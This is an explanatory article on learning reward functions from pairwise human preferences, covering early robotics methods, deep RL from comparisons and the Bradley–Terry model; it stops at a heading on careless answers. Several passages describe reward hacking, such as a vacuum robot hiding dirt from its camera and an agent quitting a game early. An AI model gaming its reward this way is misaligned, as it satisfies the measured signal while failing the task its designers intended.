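# Learning reward functions from pairwise human preferences: from early robotics and deep reinforcement learning to offline methods

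## What it means to learn a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Normally a designer writes the rule that produces these numbers, called the reward function. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person instead compares two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one, a program fits a reward function to many such choices, and the agent trains on the fitted function. The better-known term "reinforcement learning from human feedback" also covers ratings, corrections and other kinds of feedback, but Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that researchers often use the two terms interchangeably.

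### A robot that should do a backflip

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot used as a standard test. Suppose someone wants it to do backflips. At each time step, a small fraction of a second, the simulation has a *state*, which consists of the height of the body, the angles of the torso and joints, and how fast each of these is changing. The agent chooses an *action*, which for Hopper is three numbers that set the torques at its three joints, and the simulator computes the next state. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose actions from states, and in modern work it is usually a neural network. Running the policy for a while produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_H)$. A short stretch of a trajectory is a *segment*.

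The reward function $r(s,a)$ gives a number for each action in each state. Adding up these numbers along a trajectory gives the *return*:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which brought the method to deep learning, used 0.995 for its simulated robots. At that value, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 61% of an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps away for less than 1%. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task never ends.

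The agent's goal is to find the policy with the highest *expected* return, which is the return averaged over the randomness in the environment and the policy. Many algorithms look for this policy by estimating values. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards under a given policy. The Q-value of an action in that state is the expected return if the agent takes that action first and then follows the policy. A Hopper gets no reward for crouching, but the crouched state has a high value if a rewarded flip usually follows.

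### Why hand-written rewards fail

Everything above takes $r$ as given. For the backflip, somebody has to write it, and OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) includes an attempt that took the researchers two hours. In mathematical notation their code reads

$$r = \omega\,(1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,p + 0.05\,v)$$

where $\omega$ is the speed at which the torso rotates backwards, $h$ is its height, $p$ is roughly the power the motors deliver, and $v$ is the speed at which the robot slides backwards. It worked, in that the robot flipped, but the researchers found the motion a lot less elegant than the one they got from about 900 human comparisons.

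The formula rewards fast backward rotation, and gives more reward when the robot is high up. It has no term for the backflip itself or for landing on the foot, and nothing about backflips determines that height should have a weight of 0.3 rather than 0.6. According to *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), practitioners commonly design rewards this way, adjusting the function until the agent behaves acceptably, and they make mistakes even on problems small enough to write out as a table.

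*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) traces the difficulty of designing a reward function to four causes. The best known is reward hacking, where the agent collects the reward without doing the task. The survey gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward once all the dirt is gone. Because the robot detects dirt only through its camera, it can earn the reward by covering the dirt up instead of removing it. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an agent that quit a game early because staying in it brought negative rewards. In both cases the agent maximised the reward function it was given, but that function did not correctly specify the intended task.

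Another cause is that a reward has to guide training as well as define the goal. A reward of 1 for a completed backflip and 0 for everything else defines the goal perfectly, but it is nearly useless for training because a robot moving at random almost never completes a flip, so nearly all its attempts earn 0. Designers therefore add partial credit, which is called reward shaping, but each addition creates another opportunity for reward hacking. If Hopper earned a separate bonus for height, it could collect the bonus by hopping without ever turning over. OpenAI's formula closes that loophole by multiplying height by rotation, but a person had to think of that fix.

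Designers also have to set trade-offs that nobody knows in advance. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates manual design with the standard reward for a simulated walking robot, which combines staying up, moving forward and a penalty for effort. To decide how much effort a metre of progress is worth, the designer in practice trains the robot under several weightings and compares the results. Wirth and colleagues' remaining case, planning cancer treatment, is an extreme version. No benefit should outweigh the patient's death, but an infinitely negative reward breaks the standard algorithms. The designer therefore has to choose a finite number, which implies a rate at which other benefits can outweigh a death.

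### Showing and scoring

Instead of writing a reward function, a person can show the agent what to do. In inverse reinforcement learning, the algorithm uses these demonstrations to look for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour would be optimal. But many reward functions fit. A reward of zero everywhere, for instance, makes every behaviour optimal. Yu and colleagues call the problem "inherently ill-posed" for this reason, and the usual remedy is to add assumptions that pick out one candidate.

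A bigger obstacle is that the demonstrator has to be able to perform the task well. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip with the one-legged Hopper, because they would have to control its three motors many times a second. Kaufmann and colleagues add that the learner struggles to outperform its teacher, and that people often demonstrate something other than the behaviour they want from a machine. An agent that has only demonstrations also cannot find out what the person thinks of anything new it tries.

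Judging is easier than performing, so a person could instead watch the agent and assign rewards directly, but training involves too much experience for this to be practical. In OpenAI's backflip run, the agent went through about 70 hours of simulated experience, while the human evaluator spent less than one hour. Assigning rewards directly would require a person to enter a consistent number for every time step of those 70 hours, and the agent would have to wait for each one.

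A more practical version, and the serious alternative to comparisons, asks for occasional ratings and fits a reward function to them. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) have people look at one trajectory at a time and put it in a class such as "bad", "okay" or "good". Kharyal and colleagues stress that a comparison carries at most one bit of information. It is also purely relative, so a person who sees two terrible clips can call them equal but cannot say that they are terrible. Ratings can be turned into comparisons by checking which is higher, but not the other way around.

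### Why compare, then?

The argument for comparisons is that people do not score on a stable scale. Early in training, a clumsy half-flip might be the best thing Hopper has done and earn a 5 out of 5. A few hours later, the same clip might get a 2, but people would still prefer it to a clip of Hopper lying on the floor. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found it much easier for people to compare consistently than to score consistently, especially on the robot tasks. That was their experience from one project, but others have measured the difference.

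Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, with 100 people in each. Some participants gave numbers and others picked the larger of two items. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted errors. If people compared items by first scoring both in their heads, the converted answers should have had no more errors than the direct comparisons, but they had more in all seven tasks. For distances between cities, 46% of the converted answers were wrong, against 17% of the direct comparisons. For advertising taglines, where no right answer exists, the researchers measured disagreement instead, which was 31% for converted answers and 29% for direct comparisons. Comparing was also faster in every task, although part of the saving may come from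 one answer covering two items. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) reports an experiment on computer-generated gestures in which people finished each page about six seconds sooner when they compared.

Comparisons may produce fewer errors per answer than numerical scores, but each comparison also contains less information. Shah and colleagues showed that with $n$ answers about $d$ items, and noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each answer, the squared error per item is proportional to $d\sigma^2/n$ for both formats, with a constant for comparisons that depends on how far apart the items are. Comparisons are therefore more accurate when their noise is low enough, which someone planning a study can check on a few items with known answers.

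In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings through both pairwise comparisons and ratings. Agreement among the experts was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The experts made many more comparisons than ratings, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the number of judgements.

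The result does not hold everywhere. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, asked students to judge machine translations and found that raters agreed about equally often with either method. Agreement was 0.231 for five-point ratings and 0.239 for pairwise choices, where 0 is chance. Agreement on ratings rose to 0.282 when they corrected for each rater's habit of marking high or low, so simple statistics can fix some of the drifting-scale problem afterwards. The reward model they trained on the corrected ratings also did better than the one they trained on comparisons. Kreutzer's participants found comparing slightly easier than rating, but Kharyal and colleagues report that White and colleagues found rating took less mental effort.

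The format of the comparison can also change what people judge. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored language-model responses both one at a time and in pairs. The two sets of scores implied inconsistent preferences for 58% of 500 pairs. The researchers suggest that people attend to different qualities when they see two responses together. Agreement between raters therefore does not prove that they are reporting what they want.

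On balance, the case for comparisons is good for tasks like the backflip, where quality is easy to see but hard to put a number on, and weaker where raters share a workable scale. Ratings and comparisons can also be combined. In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) study how to pick the best few items from a large pool, and suggest using ratings early to separate the good from the bad and comparisons later to order the good ones. A thousand clips make 499,500 possible pairs, and comparing most of them would add little information.

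### From clips to a policy

Christiano and colleagues established a procedure that runs in a loop. The agent starts with a random policy, so Hopper twitches and falls over. The program cuts one- or two-second segments from the recorded trajectories and shows a person two of them as video clips. The person picks the better clip, declares a tie, or says the two cannot be compared, in which case the program discards the pair.

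The answers form a dataset for training a second neural network, the *reward model*, which takes a single time step as input and outputs a reward. Training adjusts the network until the segments that people preferred tend to have the higher total reward. The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two segments' totals into the probability that a person prefers one over the other. People judge whole segments, which span 15 to 60 time steps for the simulated robots, and don't indicate which moment made one better. The reward model has to learn this from many overlapping examples.

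An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy, using the reward model's output in place of a hand-written reward. This saves human time because the reward model can score millions of time steps that nobody will watch. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, human raters gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. As the policy improves, it produces new behaviour, the person compares clips of it, and the reward model learns from those comparisons. It needs these updates because a reward model trained only on clips of twitching has no basis for telling a good flip from a bad one.

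### Three things to learn from the same answers

Training a reward model is only one way to use the comparisons. Wirth and colleagues classify methods by whether the algorithm learns a policy, a preference relation or a utility function.

An algorithm can learn a *policy* directly from comparisons, without a reward function. It might keep a pool of candidate policies, show a person clips from two of them, and build the next pool from the winners. It does not need to infer why the person preferred one. This method requires many questions because answers about one pair of policies do not apply to the next pair.

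Learning a *preference relation* means training a model to predict which of two actions a person would choose in a given state. To act, the agent uses the model to compare every available action with every other and takes the one that wins most often. This works better for a game with a handful of moves than for a robot whose torques can take any value.

A *utility function* assigns each trajectory a number, usually the sum of numbers for its individual steps, so that preferred trajectories get higher numbers. Reward models in deep learning are utility functions in this sense. Such a function exists if the person can compare every pair of trajectories and their preferences contain no cycles. It need not match the values the person has in mind for each step, as long as the same policy is best under both. It can evaluate new trajectories without asking the person again, but any error in it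 carries over to the policy.

The utility approach became dominant. Kaufmann and colleagues credit it with letting researchers fit the reward model with standard supervised learning, test it separately from the policy, and train the agent on unlabelled behaviour. Researchers made little use of direct policy learning for years, until work on language models revived it.

### Online and offline

The loop above is *online*: the agent keeps generating new behaviour, and people keep comparing it, while training goes on. In *offline* learning the agent has only a fixed set of recorded behaviour and cannot try anything out. That is the natural setting where mistakes are expensive, as with a physical robot or a patient, or where logs already exist. (An "off-policy" algorithm is something else. It reuses old experience, but it may still collect more.)

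Researchers use "offline" in different ways, which can mislead readers. Kharyal and colleagues call feedback offline when the reward model learns from a fixed set of labelled trajectories. This definition doesn't specify whether the agent may still practise in the simulator afterwards. If it does, it may drift into behaviour that no label covers, and Christiano and colleagues found that reward models fitted only to comparisons from the start of training did poorly. An agent that cannot practise must instead estimate the results of actions that nobody took in the recordings.

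## Early preference learning in robotics and control, 2011 to 2017

The cycle of showing behaviour, asking for comparisons and retraining predates its use in deep learning. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, designed a version of it for swarm robotics, where many small, cheap robots work towards a shared goal. Because the goal is shared, there is no obvious reward for a single robot. Nobody can demonstrate the right behaviour, because a person can't take the place of one robot in a swarm and usually doesn't know what each robot should do. Simulators are little help, because the computation they need grows quickly with the size of the swarm, and cheap robots differ enough from one another to make the simulation inaccurate. However, a person watching the robots can still tell which of two attempts went better.

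### Ranking a robot's demonstrations

In each round the robot runs one policy for a fixed time, and the person ranks this demonstration against earlier ones. A program fits a utility function to all the rankings so far. The robot then runs randomly changed versions of its policy, scores the results with the utility function and demonstrates the best version in the next round.

The utility function needs a description of each trajectory. The researchers built this description from the robot's log, which records every sensor and motor value at each time step. The program groups similar readings into clusters, and starts a new cluster whenever a reading is too far from all existing ones. It then represents a trajectory $u$ as a list of the fractions of time the robot spent in each cluster, without having to interpret the clusters. The policy's parameters would be a poor description, because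 a tiny change in them can make the robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle and end up in a very different place.

The utility is a weighted sum of these fractions, $J(u) = w \cdot u$. A ranking support vector machine, a standard tool for learning to rank, finds the weights by solving

$$\min_{w,\,\xi}\ \tfrac12 \lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad w\cdot u_i^{+} - w\cdot u_i^{-} \ \ge\ 1-\xi_i,\quad \xi_i \ge 0$$

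where $u_i^{+}$ is the trajectory the person preferred in comparison $i$ and $u_i^{-}$ is the other one. The preferred trajectory should win by at least 1. If it falls short, $\xi_i$ measures by how much, and $C$ sets the penalty for falling short. Among the weights that do this well, the program takes the smallest.

Suppose a robot's log has three clusters, which happen to correspond to driving freely, pushing against a wall and spinning. The robot spends 70%, 10% and 20% of its time in them in one demonstration, and 30%, 50% and 20% in another. If the person prefers the first demonstration, the solution is $w = (1.25, -1.25, 0)$. The weight is positive for driving freely, negative for pushing against a wall, and zero for spinning because both demonstrations contained the same amount of it.

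Clusters that no demonstration has visited also get a weight of zero, which does not reward the robot for trying anything new. The 2011 method therefore added a bonus for differing from earlier demonstrations, and adjusted its size depending on whether new demonstrations were succeeding. Akrour and colleagues tested the method on a robot that had to reach a target in a maze, and on two robots that had to synchronise their movements.

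### Choosing the next demonstration

A bonus for being different will also lead the robot to show the person things that are different and useless. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, replaced it with a rule based on what the person's answer would be worth. Many sets of weights usually fit the rankings so far. If the robot shows a new trajectory $u$ next to the current best $u^{*}$, the person will keep whichever is better, so the value of showing $u$ is

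$$\mathrm{EUS}(u) = \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\max(w\cdot u,\; w\cdot u^{*})\big]$$

averaged over all the weights that fit. The name for this quantity is the expected utility of selection.

Suppose the current best trajectory scores 10 under every plausible set of weights. A cautious candidate scores 11 under all of them. A risky candidate scores 16 under half of them and 4 under the other half, so its average is 10. If the risky candidate scores 4, the person rejects it and keeps the old trajectory, which scores 10. The risky candidate's expected utility of selection is therefore $(16+10)/2 = 13$, against 11 for the cautious one, so the robot should demonstrate the risky candidate.

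Averaging over every possible $w$ takes too long when there are many clusters. APRIL approximates the average by fitting the support vector machine twice for each candidate, once as if the person had preferred it and once as if they hadn't. It gives more weight to an answer that fits easily with the earlier rankings.

The researchers tested APRIL on two simulated problems. In mountain car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough speed to climb out. In the cancer problem, the policy chooses a dose of chemotherapy each month for a year, and a higher dose shrinks the tumour but raises toxicity. Inverse reinforcement learning, which started from an expert demonstration, found the best policy after 7 rounds on average in mountain car and after 2 in the cancer problem. APRIL, which had no demonstration, matched it after about 15 rounds on both. CMA-ES, a general-purpose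 optimiser, did not match inverse reinforcement learning on either problem.

So a couple of dozen rankings were enough, but they were synthetic labels, given by a program instead of a person. In mountain car the program preferred the trajectory that reached the top soonest, and in the cancer problem it preferred the one with the lowest sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end of treatment. The program never made a mistake, and Akrour and colleagues left the effect of noisy rankings to later work. They later tried the approach on a physical e-puck, a small wheeled robot, in *On-board Robot Interactive Training*.

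APRIL gets one bit of feedback on each whole trajectory, but its creators pointed out that an expert might dislike a trajectory because of one fragment of it. In TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, a person watches the agent and sends positive or negative signals while it acts. The program learns to predict these signals, allowing for the person's reaction time, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted signal. It doesn't add up future rewards, because TAMER assumes that the person has already considered where the action leads. The signals give much more precise feedback about individual actions, but the person has to pay attention throughout and score on a consistent scale, which comparisons are meant to make unnecessary.

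### Ranking actions within a state

Another way to get local information is to compare actions. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2011) introduced this approach, and *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) developed it further. The program puts a simulator into some state, tries each available action and then follows the current policy. Comparing the outcomes gives preferences such as "in this state, braking is better than accelerating". The program learns from these preferences to rank the actions in any state, and this ranking becomes the new policy.

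An older method used the same simulated trials but learned only from states where one action was clearly better than all the others, which wasted a lot of information. If two actions tied for first place, the older method discarded the state, while the ranking method still learned that the other actions were worse.

Fürnkranz and colleagues measured how many sampled states each method wasted as they divided the available forces into more and more settings. When a cart had to balance a pole using 3 possible forces, the older method could learn from 59% of the sampled states and the ranking method from 74%. With 9 possible forces, the figures were 27% and 78%. As the number of actions grew, the older method's maximum success rate fell, while the ranking method's stayed about the same. These comparisons came from a numerical reward, so the experiment showed that rankings use simulation data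 efficiently, but it did not test what people could teach the agent.

Their cancer experiment removed the numerical reward. Earlier researchers working with the same patient model had needed four thresholds and eight scores to define one, and had assigned −60 to a patient's death. Fürnkranz and colleagues used only three rules:

- A treatment the patient survives is better than one the patient does not survive.
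- If the patient survives both, one treatment is better only if it is at least as good on both toxicity and final tumour size.
- In all other cases, the two are incomparable.

If one treatment causes less toxicity but leaves a larger tumour than another, neither is preferred, so the method does not require a value for how much toxicity a smaller tumour is worth. After training on 1,000 simulated patients, the learned policy had a lower death rate on 200 new simulated patients than any fixed dose or random dosing. No random mixture of the fixed doses could match its combination of toxicity and tumour size.

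The method needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state, which the swarm researchers didn't have. It also needs many comparisons. Four possible doses give six pairs of actions, and the program compared ten pairs of simulated treatments for each, or 60 comparisons per state. A doctor couldn't make that many comparisons for each of hundreds of states, as a program can.

### Short runs and a target policy

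In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) wanted questions that a person could answer easily. They objected that Akrour's 2011 method required experts to judge long demonstrations. In their method, a person sees two short runs, usually only 10 time steps long, that begin in the same state, and chooses the one closer to the desired behaviour.

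The method assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind, with unknown parameters $\theta$. For each run $\tau$, the program calculates $d(\tau,\theta)$, the average distance between that run and the runs the target policy would produce from the same starting state. The probability that the expert prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ is then

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \mid \theta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d(\tau_2,\theta)-d(\tau_1,\theta)}{\sigma}\right)$$

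where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution and $\sigma$ sets how noisy the expert is. When both runs are about equally far from the target, the expert's answer is close to a coin flip. Bayes' rule turns the answers into a probability distribution over target policies. The program draws a large sample from this distribution and uses the most probable policy in it.

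The distribution also helps choose questions. One strategy draws two policies from it, runs both from the same state, and asks the expert to compare the runs if they differ enough. Another considers a set of possible questions and picks the one whose answer should change the distribution the most. The second strategy takes about ten times as much computation, but it did slightly better on three of the four test problems.

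On mountain car, 50 questions chosen this way did as well as more than 500 random ones. Many random policies behave almost identically there, so with random questions the expert often had to compare two runs that were hard to tell apart. The researchers reported only small gains from careful selection on two other problems. A simulated acrobat needed only 25 random questions to learn its task, which left little room for improvement. On a bicycle-balancing task, the researchers started every run near balance, where good and bad riding are easy to distinguish, and random questions worked well.

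The simulated expert in these tests answered according to the same formula that the learner assumed, so the tests were about as favourable as they could be. Measuring closeness to a target also limits what the agent can learn. If the agent finds a better way to ride the bicycle than the one the expert has in mind, the formula penalises the difference. A reward function can give the new method a higher score.

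### Cutting down the set of possible rewards

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, went back to learning a reward and used it to find out how people want a car to drive. Sadigh's dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), gives the details. The reward of a trajectory is $R(\tau) = w\cdot\phi(\tau)$, where $\phi(\tau)$ contains five hand-designed totals for closeness to the edge of the road, keeping to the lane, speed, pointing along the road and avoiding the other car. Only the five weights in $w$ are unknown.

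Each question fixes a scenario, consisting of the starting positions and the other car's movements, and shows two ways of driving through it, A and B. If $\Delta = \phi(\tau_A) - \phi(\tau_B)$, the probability that the person chooses A is

$$p(A\mid w) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot\Delta}}$$

The program starts by treating all weight vectors $w$ of length at most 1 as equally likely. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of every $w$ by the probability that someone with those weights would have given that answer.

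In an example with two features, let $w_1$ be the weight on speed and $w_2$ the weight on distance from the other car. The possible weights fill a disc. Trajectory A overtakes quickly and passes close to the other car, with feature totals of $(9, 2)$. Trajectory B waits behind, with totals of $(3, 8)$. The difference is $\Delta = (6, -6)$, so A has the higher reward when $w_1 > w_2$. The line $w_1 = w_2$ cuts the disc in half. If the person chooses B, the half where $w_1 > w_2$ becomes unlikely.

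It does not disappear completely, because people make mistakes. Someone with weights $(1, 0)$, who cares only about speed, would choose B about 0.2% of the time, so the answer nearly eliminates those weights. Someone with weights $(0.8, 0.6)$ would choose B 23% of the time, so those weights remain possible, but with a lower probability.

For the next question, a pair with $\Delta = (6, 6)$ would cut the remaining half-disc into two quarter-discs, so either answer would rule out half of what is left. A pair with $\Delta = (5, -7)$ would nearly repeat the previous question. The person would very probably choose B again, which would remove only about 5% of the half-disc.

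Volume removal turns this into a rule. The program looks for the pair of trajectories that maximises

$$\min\big\{\mathbb{E}_w[1-p(A\mid w)],\ \ \mathbb{E}_w[1-p(B\mid w)]\big\}$$

The two terms are the amounts of probability that the answers A and B would remove, so the rule picks the question that removes the most in the worst case. In effect, it looks for the pair of trajectories on which the remaining weights are most evenly divided. As written, the formula also favors pairs of identical trajectories, which divide the weights evenly because everyone would answer at random, even though the answer would provide no information. Sadigh's algorithm replaces $p(A\mid w)$ with the simpler function $\min(1, e^{w\cdot\Delta})$ to speed up the calculation. This also solves the problem, because identical trajectories then remove no probability. Later researchers developed other selection rules.

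Each $\Delta$ must come from two trajectories that a car can drive, so the program constructs each question from scratch, adjusting the scenario and both cars' movements within the laws of motion. Sadigh proved that choosing questions one at a time in this way takes at most about three times as many questions as the best possible plan to remove 95% as much volume. The proof doesn't account for errors from sampling the weights or from failing to find the best question.

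In simulation, a program with hidden true weights answered the questions. Volume removal came closer to those weights than either a method that didn't select its questions for information or one that selected from a ready-made set of trajectories. Building questions from scratch helped only because trajectories had to obey the laws of motion. When the researchers let the methods choose any $\Delta$, even one that no real trajectories could produce, searching a ready-made set worked just as well.

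Sadigh and colleagues then ran a study with human participants, who each answered 10 questions. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate driving based on their learned weights and on slightly and greatly changed versions of those weights. They preferred the learned weights. But most participants ended up with very similar weights, so the study did not show that the method could adapt a car to an individual driver. Sadigh attributed the similarity to the limited features and simulator. The study design may also have contributed, because everyone started from the same initial estimate and ten answers could change it only by a limited amount.

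### Why the methods did not scale

These methods needed few answers from people largely because researchers had already reduced the problem to weighting a few chosen features. Ten choices between two options can distinguish at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possibilities. That is enough to set five weights at one of four levels each, but far too few to discover from scratch which aspects of driving matter. If a passenger cares about sudden braking and none of the five features measures it, the car cannot learn to brake gently from any number of comparisons.

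Akrour and colleagues clustered sensor data instead of designing features by hand, but this only worked when the robot had few sensors. They noted that the number of clusters grows exponentially with the number of independent dimensions in the data. If each dimension needs ten levels, two dimensions give 100 possible clusters and ten give 10 billion. A greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056 values, so almost every new image could form its own cluster, and a weight learned for one cluster would not help evaluate the next.

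Robots with many joints cause a similar problem for ranking actions. Fürnkranz and colleagues trained one classifier for each pair of actions, so a robot with seven joints and only three settings for each, which has 2,187 actions, would require about 2.4 million classifiers. Wilson's method has to compare each candidate policy's simulated runs with the expert's answers, and the largest policy in its tests had 100 parameters.

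A program that works from raw images has to learn the features as well as their weights. Neural reward models can do this, but they need many more human comparisons. Teaching the simulated Hopper robot to do a backflip took about 900, compared with the ten that Sadigh's drivers gave.

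## The Bradley–Terry model: from comparisons to a reward function

The Bradley–Terry model is the usual rule for connecting a reward model's numbers to people's choices between clips.

### From chess ratings to preferences

The rule is much older than reinforcement learning. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces it to the late 1920s. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that people compare two things by forming a noisy impression of each and choosing the one with the stronger impression. Shortly afterwards the mathematician Ernst Zermelo developed what became the Bradley–Terry model to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and in 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived it from the assumption that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are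 available.

In the original form, every item $i$ has a positive strength $\pi_i$, and

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}$$

An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. Odds multiply along a chain, so if A beats B at 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1. This is a strong assumption, and it means the model cannot represent circular preferences, such as those of someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

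Reward learning replaces the strengths with scores that can take any value, by setting $\pi_i = e^{r_i}$. The formula becomes

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 when the scores are equal. Only the difference between the scores matters. Elo ratings in chess use the same curve in different units. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1, so a difference of 1 in reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

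### Where the logistic curve comes from

Thurstone's idea of noisy impressions leads to this formula if the noise has a particular shape. Suppose clip A has the score $r_A$, and a person's impression of it is $X_A = r_A + \text{noise}$. Let the noise follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right:

$$P(X_A \le x) = \exp\!\big(-e^{\,r_A-x}\big)$$

The person prefers A if $X_A$ is greater than $X_B$. To find the probability of that, take each possible value $x$ of the first impression, multiply its probability density by the probability that the second impression is lower, and add up the results:

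$$P(A\succ B)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \underbrace{e^{\,r_A-x}\exp\!\big(-e^{\,r_A-x}\big)}_{\text{density of } X_A}\;\underbrace{\exp\!\big(-e^{\,r_B-x}\big)}_{P(X_B\le x)}\,dx$$

Substituting $u=e^{-x}$ turns this into a simple exponential integral:

$$P(A\succ B)=\int_0^\infty e^{r_A}\exp\!\big(-(e^{r_A}+e^{r_B})\,u\big)\,du=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}$$

Thurstone assumed normally distributed noise. The difference between two normal variables is also normal, so his model replaces $\sigma$ with the normal cumulative distribution function $\Phi$, which Wilson and colleagues used for their short robot runs. Hamilton and colleagues describe 1967 arguments for both normal and Gumbel noise. The noise in an impression is approximately normal if the impression is the average of many small stimuli, and often approximately Gumbel if it is the strongest of many stimuli.

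The two versions usually give very similar fits. With suitable scaling, their curves never differ by more than one percentage point, but the relative difference is large when a clearly worse item is preferred. At a score difference of 5, the probability of this is about 1 in 150 under the logistic curve and about 1 in 600 under the scaled normal curve. A single mistaken answer about an obvious pair therefore distorts the fit of the normal model more.

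The noise can also come from the choice of rater. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) treat each rater's answers as fixed and the assignment of raters to questions as random. On this view, one person's quirks do not average out over a thousand questions, as they would if a thousand people answered one question each.

### Scoring a whole clip

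A chess player's rating is based on many games, but most clips appear in only one comparison. Sun and colleagues note the same contrast in work on language models. Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, had ranked 130 models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average. A dataset for reward learning often has half as many comparisons as items. This is far too few to estimate a separate score for each of $N$ items, which takes at least on the order of $N\log N$ comparisons.

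The remedy is to calculate the score from features of the item, so that an answer about one clip also changes the scores of similar clips. With hand-designed features and a weight for each, this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two clips' features, and it is the formula Sadigh and colleagues used for driving. Christiano and colleagues used a neural network $\hat r$ instead, and made the score of a clip the sum of the predicted rewards of its steps:

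$$\hat P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

This sum is the segment's partial return. It has no discount factor, which means assuming that people don't care when something happens within the clip. That is a mild assumption for clips of one or two seconds.

### How one answer changes the reward model

Suppose the reward model gives clip 1 a partial return of 2.0 and clip 2 a partial return of 1.0. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.731$. Training compares this prediction with the person's answer, using the cross-entropy loss

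$$L=-\mu_1\log \hat P-\mu_2\log(1-\hat P)$$

where $\hat P$ is the predicted probability for clip 1. If the person chose clip 1, then $\mu_1=1$ and $\mu_2=0$, and if they chose clip 2, the values are the other way round. The loss is $-\ln 0.731 = 0.313$ if the person chose clip 1, and $-\ln 0.269 = 1.313$ if they chose clip 2. Minimising the total loss over all comparisons means finding the reward function that makes the collected answers most probable.

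The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the network's parameters $\theta$ the opposite way. For one comparison it is

$$\nabla_\theta L=(\hat P-\mu_1)\Big(\sum_t\nabla_\theta\hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)-\sum_t\nabla_\theta\hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t)\Big)$$

If the person chose clip 1, the first factor is $0.731-1=-0.269$. Training then raises the reward of every step in clip 1 and lowers the reward of every step in clip 2, each with a weight of 0.269. If the person chose clip 2, the directions reverse and the weight is 0.731, because the model had assigned that choice a lower probability. An answer that the model already predicts with near certainty changes the rewards very little.

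The loss depends only on the sum of the predicted rewards in each clip, so it adjusts the reward of every step in a clip equally. Suppose clip 1 shows Hopper crouching for 10 steps and then flipping for 15, while clip 2 shows it crouching for 10 steps and then lying on the floor for 15. If the person chooses clip 1, the crouching steps in clip 1 raise the reward for crouching and those in clip 2 lower it by the same amount. The reward for crouching therefore stays the same, while flipping gains reward and lying on the floor loses it. Other comparisons cancel out other behaviors that both clips share, so over hundreds of them, reward accumulates on the steps that distinguish winning clips from losing ones.

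The learned reward can still be wrong. If Hopper crouches only just before a flip, no comparison separates the two, and crouching will earn some of the reward. An agent that trains on this reward may learn to crouch and stay there. In online learning, the next batch of clips then includes crouching without flipping, and people will prefer real flips, which corrects the reward. A fixed dataset gains no new clips, so the error cannot be corrected this way.

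### Careless answers and ties

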